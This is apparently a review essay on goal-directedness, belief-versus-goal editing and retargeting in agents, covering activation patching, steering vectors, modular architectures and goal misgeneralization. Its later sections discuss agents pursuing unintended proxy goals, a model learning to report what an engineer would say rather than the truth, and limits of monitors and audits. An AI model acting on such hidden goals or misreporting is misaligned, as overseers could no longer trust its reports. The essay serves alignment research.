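*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that changed what an agent registered about its surroundings, whereas the Sokoban experiments changed what the agent planned to do. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained a complete grid as text, with different symbols for the agent, the goal and walls, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing and then output one move. The task was simpler than a decision transformer's because the whole environment was visible, but the model still had to extract the goal's position from the prompt and use it to choose a move.

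They first trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations at the end of the prompt. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of a square correctly about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstruction was blurry, but on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

They then used activation patching on pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two grids shared no optimal move and the model chose an optimal move in each. Each patch covered one of four sites: the whole grid, only the changed squares, the tokens just before the written reasoning, or the tokens just after it.

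Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once always changed it, but only when applied at the grid tokens or the token immediately before the move. In a control where the patch should have left the best move unchanged, the model kept its move in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

Even when the patch worked, it changed the model's belief about the grid rather than its goal. Both prompts contain the instruction to reach the goal symbol, and the patched activations differ only because the goal or the agent is in a different position. A model that walks towards the goal's patched position is still following its original instruction, but in the real grid it would walk to a square that doesn't contain the goal.

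Changing the move by patching the grid tokens at every layer is little evidence of whether the network separates environment inference from action selection. Later tokens get information about the grid only through the activations at the grid tokens, so replacing those activations at every layer is essentially the same as putting the other grid in the prompt. That would change the move whether the network contains a map and a planner or a huge table that assigns a move to each grid. Patching the token just before the move is similarly uninformative, because the network computes its output from the top layer's activations at that position, so replacing them replaces the answer.

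A more informative patch would transfer only one piece of information. Suppose two grids differ in both the walls and the goal. Researchers could replace only the part of the activations that represents the goal's position and check whether the network's move is optimal for the new goal with the old walls. A network that had only memorised moves for whole grids would be unlikely to pass this test.

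The failure of single-layer patches is harder to interpret. By layer 15, the network may already have copied the goal's original position from the grid tokens to later tokens, and a patch at the grid tokens would not remove those copies. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the move is distributed across layers. This is compatible with the network storing a separate map in several places or having no separate map at all. Still, researchers could read the grid from activations at a site where replacing them had no effect on the move.

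Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's choices depend on more than the written instruction. They placed a useless key in some grids, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Where two paths were equally short and one contained a key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A new instruction is the simplest way to retarget a language model, but it may leave such tendencies in place.

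### Selecting a subgoal

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of an edit to a goal. The researchers trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visit coloured squares in a set order. The training records contain observations and actions, but no rewards and no labels for where the expert is heading. A transformer learned from records of a 7 × 7 grid. A state-space model, a type of recurrent network, learned from records of a simulated four-legged robot that the expert controls joint by joint.

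To predict the next move well, the network has to infer which square the expert is trying to reach, and linear probes confirmed that it does. The probes' confidence in the correct subgoal rose as the expert revealed more of its path. It also rose through the layers up to about the middle of the network, then stayed high through the remaining layers.

For each subgoal g, Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a matrix U(g) that edits the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to:

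e ← e + U(g)e

They kept the network's weights fixed and trained the matrices on more expert records labelled with subgoals. To give the network a new task, they switched on the matrices in the required order. The test task in the grid had twelve coloured squares, compared with six in training, and the robot's test task had four instead of three. Both tasks combined the subgoals in orders absent from training. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole sequence, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the run.

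Researchers could read the subgoal in layers from the middle of the network to the last, but the agents succeeded at a high rate when the matrix acted near the middle and less often when it acted elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that turning a subgoal into individual moves takes several layers, so an edit close to the output comes too late. This is some evidence that the network determines a goal before it selects an action, as the two-step picture requires.

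The edit also passes the test of moving the goal object. The coloured squares, walls and starting position were random in every episode, so neither a stored route nor a false belief about one location could have produced these results. A matrix for "go to blue" has to work wherever the blue square is. The agent must also get around walls and avoid the other colours, so its knowledge of the grid must still work after the edit.

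In another sense, though, this edits a belief, because the network was predicting an expert and the matrix overrode its inference about what the expert wanted. The goal is part of the inferred environment here, as it was for the DPT in Dark Room. The experiment shows that researchers can change the goal while leaving the agent's knowledge of walls and squares usable. It doesn't show that they could give the network a goal that no expert in the records had pursued.

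The matrices may have improved the agent's play as well as redirecting it, because the expert records they learned from were closer to optimal than those the network had first learned from. A matrix trained on recorded moves might also add some of its own rules for choosing moves. Kobayashi and colleagues limited this by restricting each matrix to a small number of directions in activation space.

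They then removed the need for labels by training a second network, the metacontroller, to generate the matrices and determine when to switch between them. Its switches closely matched the moments when the expert turned to a new subgoal. This worked only if the original network stayed fixed. When they trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and did not switch again for the later subgoals.

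With the metacontroller in place, the researchers trained a new policy to earn reward on the longer tasks by choosing subgoals instead of individual moves. The original network completed these tasks by chance only around once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve it within a million episodes. The new policy reached a high success rate. In the shop, the equivalent would be to train a new decision rule on top of the old belief about demand. But the researchers' policy could use skills that the network had already learned for each subgoal, whereas a shop that has only ever maximised revenue might have no such skills for a different goal.

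### Steering with a reward gradient

Someone who wants to retarget an agent may not know where it represents its goal. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) derives an edit from a score for the desired behaviour. The paper's first test uses a small network trained only to reach a goal square, which it can do by an upper or a lower route. The researchers introduced a preference between the routes after training.

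Contrastive steering, a common alternative, averages the activations from runs on each route and adds the difference between the averages. It failed to change the agent's choice. At the fork, the agent receives the same input whichever route it is about to take, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. The activations differ only after the routes split, when they reflect where the agent is rather than why it went there. That later difference can help identify the route, but adding it doesn't affect the choice at the fork.

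Policy Gradient Steering instead uses the actions. For each recorded decision, it computes the direction in activation space that would make the chosen action more likely, and weights this direction by how well things turned out. The steering vector is the average:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here G is the later reward under the new preference, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. The gradient is taken with respect to the activations. If a different policy generated the data, an extra factor approximately corrects for the difference in how the two policies choose actions. The agent then runs with αv added to its activations, where α sets the strength.

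For a simple case, let the activation be a single number that raises the log-odds of going up by one for each unit. The agent goes up 43% of the time, and the new preference gives a reward of 1 for going up and −1 for going down. With a baseline of zero, the gradients are 0.57 for going up and −0.43 for going down, so the average is

0.43 × 1 × 0.57 + 0.57 × (−1) × (−0.43) ≈ 0.49

The vector is positive, so adding it makes the upper route more likely. Runs on both routes contribute to this, including those that the new preference penalises.

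The table gives the average results when the researchers fitted each method to runs of the unedited policy.

| Method | Chance of upper route when preferred | Chance of lower route when preferred | Path length when upper preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% | 4.36 |
| Contrastive steering | 41% | 52% | 4.33 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% | 4.59 |

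Policy Gradient Steering achieved almost the same shifts from one demonstration of each route. When Poupart and colleagues compared methods at the same overall change in the action probabilities, the steering vector required 32 numbers, compared with 484 for fine-tuning. Removing the vector restores the original policy.

The edit changed how the agent chooses between two routes, but not its destination. Nothing about the edit suggests that the agent has a new belief about the grid. The agent may now prefer the upper route, or it may just tend to step upwards at the fork. A grid in which the upper route begins with a downward step would distinguish the two.

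It is similarly unclear what the vectors encode in their chess experiment. They used Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a particular skill level, and fitted a separate vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. On new puzzles of the same type, each vector raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.403 on average, which multiplies its typical probability by 1.5. With all three vectors active, the average gain was 0.804, a factor of 2.2.

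Poupart and colleagues take this as evidence that compatible objectives reinforce one another. But if the vectors for pins and skewers also help with forks, they probably promote something all three tactics share, such as forcing moves. It could then be hard to use the vectors separately, for example to get more forks and fewer pins. The experiment also does not show whether the network acquired a new aim or just became better at finding moves it already tended to favour.

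The method needs only a score and a way to compute gradients, so it can work on a network that doesn't separate inference from action selection, and its success isn't evidence of that separation. Without the separation, it is hard to predict how one fixed vector will affect behaviour across environments. In the earlier table of markets, a unit cost of 0.20 raises the best price by 0.10 in all three, so adding a constant to the price is enough. Switching from maximising revenue to selling 0.3 units requires an increase of 0.20 in market (1, 1), 0.10 in (1, 2) and 0.35 in (2, 2), which no constant can provide. A vector added at an earlier layer could have a different effect in each market, but only if the later layers still have access to the differences between the markets.

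## Systems built with a separate environment-inference stage

Designers can build the agent in two parts from the start instead of editing a finished network. One module estimates the environment, and the other uses that estimate to choose actions. Researchers have built such systems for years, mostly to help agents adapt to new tasks rather than to make them easier to audit or retarget.

### Inferring the task first

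In *VariBAD* (2019), an early design of this kind, an encoder reads the agent's experience and outputs a probability distribution over z, a short vector that represents the task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the policy as an ordinary network that takes the current state and this distribution as inputs. Past experience therefore affects the action only through the distribution and the current state, which is half of what a clean split requires.

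The encoder has its own training objective. A decoder tries to reconstruct the experience τ from z, and together they maximise

E[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))

The expectation measures how well z explains the observed states and rewards. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from the prior p(z). VariBAD blocks the policy's gradients from reaching the encoder. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) explains that these gradients would bias the task estimate towards whatever helps the current policy and make training less stable. Blocking them also helps with retargeting, because the encoder can keep facts that the current goal doesn't need, such as the size of a market.

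A clean split also requires keeping the goal out of the inference, which is harder to achieve. The decoder also predicts rewards, so when tasks have different reward functions, z has to encode the goal as well as the dynamics.

Soufi Enavati and colleagues' own system, CRAFT, also removes actions from the encoder's input, so that the estimate depends less on which policy collected the data. They report faster adaptation than earlier task-inference methods on a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. But the remaining inputs can still reveal the actions, as with the dashboard brake light. For example, an encoder that sees units sold and revenue can recover the price. If it saw only units sold, it would lose information it needs, because five units a day fits both the sensitive market at a price of 5 and the loyal market at a price of 10.

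### Separate models of the world and the driver

In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) modeled the world separately from the policy for a different reason. They wanted to prevent the 2021 decision transformer's mistake of choosing a risky action because it had once turned out well. Their SeParated Latent Trajectory (SPLT) transformer learns two models from recorded driving, each with an encoder and a decoder.

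Both encoders compress a stretch of recorded states and actions into a code of at most four bits. The policy decoder predicts the next action from its code and the preceding states and actions. Its code is meant to capture a driving style, such as following closely or keeping a distance. The world decoder predicts the next state, the reward and the remaining return, and its code is meant to capture events such as an oncoming car turning. Each model minimises its prediction errors plus a small penalty that encourages use of all the available codes.

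The encoders play no part at deployment. Instead, the program pairs each of up to 16 driving styles with each of up to 16 futures, simulates all 256 combinations, and selects

max over driving styles of (min over futures of the predicted return)

The car carries out the first action of the selected plan, and the program then repeats the search.

In a simple test, a car follows another that brakes hard half the time and speeds away otherwise. A decision transformer given the highest return in the data as its target crashed every time the leading car braked, and earned an average return of 28.5. With a hand-tuned target it earned 73.4. SPLT never crashed and earned 78.5, almost the same as the best controller in the data. The advantage shrank in more realistic driving. In an unfamiliar simulated town, SPLT completed 96.3% of routes, compared with 96.0% for the tuned decision transformer and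 99.0% for a value-based method without a world model. SPLT's main advantage over the decision transformer is that it doesn't need a tuned target return.

SPLT separates predicting the world from choosing an action, but it does not compute a belief about which environment it is in. Both decoders take the recent history as direct input, and the search does not weight futures by their probability. In the two-market shop, a price of 5 earns at least 25 dollars, while a price of 10 earns 50 in the loyal market and nothing in the sensitive one. A max-min rule chooses 5 even if the sales record makes the loyal market 90% likely, when a price of 10 would earn more on average (45 dollars against 36.25). A manager would have no belief to correct, but she could look at the simulated futures to see which ones ruled out the higher price. Villaflor and colleagues found that their world model predicted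 both behaviours of the leading car.

The goal enters the search as a score, which is harder to replace than it looks because the world model learned to predict returns under the old reward, and the policy decoder generates only the kinds of driving in its training records. A passenger who wanted the car to pull over and wait would get the best of 16 driving styles, possibly none of which stops. The experiments don't include training SPLT on one reward and then planning for another.

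### A task representation for a decision transformer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-DT*, combined task inference with a decision transformer. (This is not the group behind the pricing experiments.) Their encoder turns the last few steps of experience into a vector z. Two decoders then use z, the state and the action to predict the reward r and the next state s′, with the loss

(r − predicted r)² + (s′ − predicted s′)²

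After this stage, the encoder is frozen and the decision transformer is trained to predict recorded actions, with z added to each triple of return-to-go, state and action.

They chose this loss because recorded behaviour can reveal the task. If every recorded agent walks towards its own goal, an encoder can identify the task from the direction of travel, which becomes misleading when a new agent explores at random. The loss uses rewards and transitions, which do not depend on who is acting. It doesn't completely rule out the shortcut, because the direction of travel also helps to predict where the reward will be.

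Meta-DT also gives the transformer a prompt, which at deployment is a short segment of the agent's earlier attempts at the task. Meta-DT picks the segment that the world model predicts worst, so that the prompt supplies information that z lacks. The table gives average returns for each combination of inputs. In Ant-Dir and Cheetah-Dir, a simulated robot must run in a particular direction, and in Point-Robot it must reach a particular position.

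| Input added to the recent history | Ant-Dir | Cheetah-Dir | Point-Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 474 | −17.0 |
| Prompt | 290 | 551 | −16.4 |
| z | 369 | 542 | −10.6 |
| z and prompt | 412 | 608 | −10.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that z matters more than the prompt. This is clear in Point-Robot, but in Cheetah-Dir the prompt alone did about as well as z alone. In Ant-Dir, the prompt alone provided more than half of the total improvement, although that estimate is noisy. The transformer can therefore get the same information from either z or the prompt, and correcting z would leave the prompt unchanged. Even without the prompt, the input would still include the recent history.

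These three environments vary only the goal, so z largely describes the goal. Giving the agent the z of another task would directly test retargeting, but Meta-DT's main experiments measure returns with the encoder's own estimate of z.

*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, CoTA-DT, that lets people set z by describing the task in words. CoTA-DT trains its encoder to tell tasks apart, match a written description of the task, predict the next reward and state, and predict the remaining return. For a new task, the program starts with z at zero and adjusts it until it matches a description such as "Navigate to position (-0.75, 0.93)". Once the agent has collected enough experience, the encoder uses that experience to recompute z.

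Without any prior data on the test tasks, CoTA-DT scored 981 in Ant-Dir and Meta-DT scored 411. However, Meta-DT was not given the descriptions, and an earlier decision transformer that was given them scored 955. CoTA-DT's lead over this earlier text-based model was larger on a set of robot-arm tasks, where CoTA-DT scored 1,293, the earlier model 1,104 and Meta-DT 994. Removing the objective that matches z to descriptions lowered CoTA-DT's score on those tasks to 868.

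Zhao and colleagues also inspected z. In Point-Robot, the vectors for different goal positions formed a ring, and each vector lay next to the embedding of its goal's description, so an auditor could read the agent's goal from the position of z on the ring. Setting z from a description comes close to retargeting, but in these tests the description always matched the reward. If a user described one goal while the environment rewarded another, the encoder would later receive those rewards and might move z back toward the rewarded goal. The operator would have to hold z fixed, and would lose whatever else the encoder learned during the task.

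CoTA-DT is less separated than Meta-DT in other respects. Its z mixes the dynamics, the goal, the expected return and the agent's progress through the task. A single language model with one set of trained adjustments also handles the descriptions, predictions and actions.

### A strict bottleneck

Meta-DT and CoTA-DT leave other routes open, so their results don't show what a strict interface would do. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* Their networks make predictions rather than decisions. A network sees 16 to 128 examples generated by

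y = g(x, z)

and must predict y for a new x. The hidden z plays the role of the environment. In the simplest case, g multiplies x by a slope z.

In a standard transformer, the new x can attend to every example. Mittal and colleagues compared this design with a two-part version. In that version, a context transformer compresses the examples into a fixed-length vector, and a separate predictor receives only that vector and the new x. The two designs have about the same number of parameters and train on prediction error alone. Since the context transformer does not receive the new x, it cannot put the answer in the vector.

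They expected the bottleneck to help in unfamiliar conditions because it should force the network to work out z, whereas a standard transformer can copy the answers of similar examples. In the regression and classification tests, they drew the new x from a distribution three times as wide as in training. In three other tests, they combined familiar parts of z in new ways. These used visual pattern puzzles, gene expression data, and Alchemy, a game in which potions change stones according to hidden rules.

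The bottleneck gave no significant advantage over the standard transformer. Both designs did well on ordinary test data, and they performed about equally on the classification tests and the new combinations. In regression with unfamiliar x, both did much worse, and the standard transformer lost slightly less accuracy.

Mittal and colleagues then tested which part of the model was at fault. Adding a loss that trained the vector to encode the true z barely helped, and even without it, a linear probe could recover z accurately on most tasks. On most tasks, replacing the learned predictor with the true formula g greatly improved performance on unfamiliar data. The context transformer had therefore inferred z correctly, but the predictor had not learned to use it outside the training range. The main exception was a task where z was all the weights of a small neural network, probably too many to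 infer from the examples.

Suppose the slope is 2 and nearly every x in training lies between −2 and 2. A predictor can fit this data by approximating multiplication only in that range, and might then answer 9 instead of 12 when x is 6. An auditor who checked the slope would find it correct and approve the wrong answer. The regression tests used examples no different from those in training, so they did not test the context transformer on anything new.

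The bottleneck did make the network easier to inspect and edit. The hidden rules of Alchemy have three parts, and Mittal and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the portion of the vector that represented each one. They then replaced that portion with its counterpart from another task and checked whether the network predicted correctly under the new combination of rules. This worked at the bottleneck but not in the standard transformer. Their score corrects for cases where the new rule doesn't change the answer. If leaving the vector unchanged would give the right answer 60% of the time, an accuracy of 90% scores (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

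This is the kind of partial swap that the grid experiments on GPT-OSS-20B lacked. It shows that a network can combine one corrected fact with the facts it already had, but it is not evidence of retargeting, because the predictor's task never changed.

The hand-coded formula suggests a way to retarget. A designer could train a pricing network to output α and β through a bottleneck, apply the formula α/(2β) to maximise revenue, and later substitute (α − 0.3)/β to sell 0.3 units. But this requires a goal simple enough to write as a formula and a training signal that determines both parameters, such as a sales forecast.

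### Changing the goal while the state stays fixed

EVOKE encourages a similar division without separate modules. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, train language models to act in text-based environments, and start from the observation that a change of goal doesn't change what an action does. They write the value of action a in state s, after history h, under goal g as

J(g, s, h, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × u(g, h, s, a, s′)

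T is the probability of each next state s′ and is the same for every goal, while u measures how useful that state is for the current goal. Ordinary training gives each visited state a single goal, so a model can do well by learning which action usually comes next. At an online checkout, for example, it can learn to always place the order.

EVOKE collects states from the model's own attempts. It keeps the state, history and available actions fixed while a second language model proposes alternative goals. The training program carries out candidate actions from that state, and the second model labels them by their observed results. At a checkout, for example, whether placing the order is right depends on whether the customer wants to buy now or change the selection.

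The model then learns to rank the actions. With one right action and one wrong one, the main part of the loss is

log(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the right action's score minus the wrong one's, and each score is the average log-probability of the action's tokens. Under the other goal the two actions trade places and d changes sign. A model that ignores the goal therefore has a combined loss of log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d), which is never less than 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that responds to the goal can bring it close to zero.

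Guo and colleagues compared several training methods on household tasks, all starting from the same three-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations. The table gives success rates in games that did not appear in training.

| Further training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Ranking, original goals only | 82.8% |
| Ranking, original goals, same number of updates as EVOKE | 85.9% |
| Imitating the right actions, with alternative goals | 84.3% |
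| Ranking with alternative goals (EVOKE) | 91.8% |

A direct test of goal changes used 812 pairs of goals. Each pair shares a state and history but requires different actions. Before the further training, the model chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, and over half of its errors were actions that would have suited the other goal. EVOKE reduced errors of this kind to 6.4% of decisions, compared with 10.7% for imitation on the same goals.

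Linear probes suggest that the model didn't need to learn what its actions do. In cases where an action's result depends on the situation, a probe could predict the result with over 97% accuracy before the model was trained on these games. With random weights, the accuracy was 65% to 68%. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that EVOKE teaches the model to use knowledge it already has. The probes support this only indirectly, because the model may not use information that a probe can read.

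The paired test is close to retargeting, since only the goal changes. But the model reads the goal together with the history, so the goal could affect what it infers about the environment. The model could also have learned a separate set of rules for each type of household goal. An experiment could test this by correcting one fact inside the model and checking whether its choices improve for every goal that depends on that fact. The environments are easier than the pricing task in one respect, because most of their rules are common knowledge that a language model learns in pretraining, while a shop has to infer demand from its sales.

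### How a designed interface can fail

A bottleneck limits how much information passes between modules, but doesn't determine what that information means. If both parts of a pricing network train together on revenue-maximising prices, the inference module can work out the price itself and send "10" instead of "loyal". With only two possible markets, this would pass many audits, because a probe could read the market from the number, and changing the number to 5 would correct the price in a sensitive market. The problem would appear only when the shop tried to sell eight units and faced other markets with the same best price. Mittal and colleagues' design avoids this by withholding the new x from the context transformer. A shop could similarly withhold the goal from the inference module and vary it during training, so that training tests more facts about the market.

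VariBAD and Meta-DT train the inference module only on predictions. This keeps the action out of the message the module sends, but predicting rewards lets the goal into it. When the reward is a known function of what the agent observes, designers can leave out reward prediction. For example, a shop's inference module needs to predict only units sold, and the action module can receive the goal separately. This would not work in Point-Robot unless the agent were told its destination, because it discovers the goal from its rewards.

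The action module may also ignore the message. Villaflor and colleagues note that powerful decoders often learn to ignore their codes, so they added the code to every state and action in the sequence and weakened the penalty on it. In a system like Meta-DT, the risk grows with the length of the history. After a week of sales, the record alone identifies the market, so training does not push the transformer to rely on z instead. If a manager then changed z from "loyal" to "sensitive", z would contradict the sales record, which never happened in training, and the transformer might go on charging 10. Removing the history from the action module's input would force it to use z, but the module would lose any useful information that z omits.

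An action module may depend on z without using it as a description of the environment. Meta-DT's transformer learns to imitate recorded actions, so it may use z as a label for what the recorded agents did in similar tasks. If the recorded shops always charged 4 in sensitive markets, the transformer would learn to charge 4 whenever z indicates a sensitive market, even though 5 earns more. Freezing the encoder holds constant how z represents the market, but doesn't determine how the transformer uses z.

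A module that plans with predictions can also exploit their errors. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that policies trained on simulated futures may adapt to flaws in the model, and that accurate prediction does not guarantee a useful representation for control. Suppose a shop compares 16 prices that would all earn the same revenue, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two dollars. The price with the highest forecast will earn about 3.50 dollars less than predicted, on average, because the shop has picked the forecast with the largest overestimate. A manager who checked all 16 forecasts would find no bias, since the errors average out to zero.

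## Experiments on goal misgeneralization and what a monitor could detect

An agent built in two parts can still pursue an unintended goal, so someone has to notice when it does. An agent with a wrong goal can behave just like one with a wrong belief or too little skill. These are hard to tell apart in CoinRun, a platform game in which agents ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### Three explanations for a missed coin

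An agent might run past a coin for any of three reasons. It may misjudge where the coin is, perhaps because it doesn't recognise a coin that isn't beside the end wall. It may recognise the coin but pursue something else, such as the end of the level. Or it may aim for the coin but lack the skill to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues use only two categories, capability failure and goal misgeneralization, and misidentifying the coin could count as either. In slides on the work, they give an agent with corrupted observations as their example of a capability failure. But the paper's formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is for an agent that optimises some reward and for a fixed policy without a goal. A path that looks purposeful by this test but earns low reward counts as goal misgeneralization. An agent that mistook the end wall for the coin would walk there purposefully,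 so it would be classified with agents that ignore coins.

With a clean split, three readings would separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Inferred coin position | Goal | Action, given that position and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges the position | Wrong | Reach the coin | Suitable |
| Pursues something else | Correct | Reach the end | Suitable |
| Lacks the skill | Correct | Reach the coin | Unsuitable |

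Researchers could then confirm the diagnosis by writing the coin's true position into the agent's belief. An agent that had misjudged the position should turn back, while one trying to reach the end of the level would keep going.

Langosco and colleagues' evidence is mainly behavioural. It suggests that lack of skill doesn't explain why the agents missed the coins, because they got past the obstacles and the coins were in accessible places. It is less decisive about whether the cause was a mistaken belief or a different goal. Agents pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. This shows that such a network can learn to recognise a coin anywhere, but not that the original agents did.

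In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases, which they interpret as a goal of moving right rather than reaching the wall. An agent with the goal of reaching the coin and the belief that coins are always further right would do the same. The network may not have separate representations for a monitor to read, because the coin and the end of the level were in the same place during training, and a single internal estimate of where to go would have been enough.

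The wall test also shows that a critic's values can mislead an auditor. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An auditor relying on those values would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the actor ran straight through it.

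Success rates can mislead too. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Arghal and colleagues had better evidence that the language model in a grid world had limited skill. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change their accuracy. They also compared its moves with the map they decoded from its activations, and found the two broadly consistent. A move that is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map suggests that the model has a wrong belief about the grid.

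*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a design that uses questions instead of probes. In simulated household tasks, the researchers ask the model where the agent is, what it holds, where it last saw the objects it needs and what kind of step comes next. If the answers about the situation are right but the chosen step is wrong, the fault probably lies after inference. This assumes that the answers reflect what the model acts on.

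### Goals that agree on the training data

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether training can guarantee such answers. Their argument rests on a more general result about goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if

optimal policies for U = optimal policies for Ũ, under every training distribution

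The two-market shop fits this definition, with maximising revenue as one objective and selling five units as the other. In a market that buys 5.5 − p units at price p, revenue is highest at a price of $2.75, which earns about $7.56, while selling five units requires a price of $0.50 and earns $2.50.

An agent that maximises revenue in the two training markets and sells five units everywhere else is optimal throughout training, so the training reward gives no reason to reject it. Friedl and colleagues assume a training method that may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, including this one. More data from the same two markets would not rule it out, because its goal and the goal of maximising revenue everywhere fit that data equally well.

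The result shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. It depends heavily on the assumption, because real training methods favour some solutions over others.

Friedl and colleagues apply the argument to honesty. Suppose a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If every training label is right, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" are both optimal, so training may produce a model that simulates the engineer. The two policies give different answers later, on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer instead makes predictable mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable agent will learn to reproduce them. Asking an agent about its beliefs or its goal therefore does not reliably resolve the ambiguity.

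Behaviour also doesn't always show whether the goal or the belief is wrong, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same price, such as 0.35 in the earlier example.

### Whether access to internals escapes the argument

The impossibility result covers only training feedback that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work. Two deterministic networks of the same design that act differently in some new market must have different weights, so the weights contain the information needed to tell the networks apart, but it is difficult to know how to read it.

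A probe needs labelled examples of each goal. If all the examples come from the two training markets, both labels fit every example, so the probe can't learn to tell the goals apart. Researchers could add examples from markets where the goals diverge, but if they have such markets, they can also observe the agent's prices there or train the agent on them.

Editing the belief offers more. If inference and decision were cleanly split, researchers could make the shop's network believe in a market that doesn't exist and see what price it sets. A fabricated sales record might do the same without access to internals, but then an odd price could also come from faulty inference, which the edit rules out. The edit still requires a decision rule that works for beliefs the network never held in training, and Mittal and colleagues' predictors often failed outside their training range even when the inferred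 z was correct.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that many different networks can realise the same goal, so there may be no common trace to find. Its experiments trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers trained on the raw weights could tell which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against reading goals from activations or from the effects of edits, because running each network on data from both tasks would probably have identified its task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites alignment audits that recovered hidden objectives researchers had implanted in models.

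### What agents pursue when training leaves the goal open

When training leaves several goals possible, they may not be equally likely. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured which ones agents adopt. Their agents see an 8 × 8 maze as an image and earn a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object. Others trained on two in sequence, with three million steps on each. This gave 108 agents, and further training runs with distracting objects brought the total to 298.

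Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes absent from training, with 100 episodes per pair. Training did not require consistent choices between such objects. Even so, a per-agent score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

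Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Their model of these effects, latent policy gradients, gives each feature a value that training adjusts. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Leaving out the interactions between features, training on an object changes each feature's value by

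change = shortfall × s² / (sum of s² over the object's features)

The shortfall is the difference between the object's current value and the value it needs for the agent to pursue it reliably. The saliency, s, measures how readily the agent learns the feature. Suppose the required value is 1, all values start at zero, and shape has twice the saliency of colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" 0.2. A red ring then has a value of 0.2 and a shortfall of 0.8, so training on it adds 0.64 to "ring" and 0.16 to "red". The agent would still prefer a blue cross (0.8) to a blue ring (0.64), although its latest training rewarded only rings.

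The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. After fitting it to agents trained in one stage, Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A version based only on the final stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same architecture and kind of maze.

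An auditor could use such a model to decide which wrong goals to look for, given an agent's training history. The auditor could not use it to distinguish a wrong goal from a mistaken belief, because an agent that walks to a blue cross may value crosses or may have mistaken the blue cross for the red one.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

Another approach is to find situations where the intended goal and a proxy diverge, and train on them. Researchers mostly agree that this works, but the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained with cheese placed in a region near the upper right corner kept using location as a proxy until the region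 was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines what happens when such levels are rare. Standard training maximises average return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one level in 1,000 separates the goals, ignoring the true goal lowers average return by at most 0.001. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average return could easily produce an agent that ignores the true goal.

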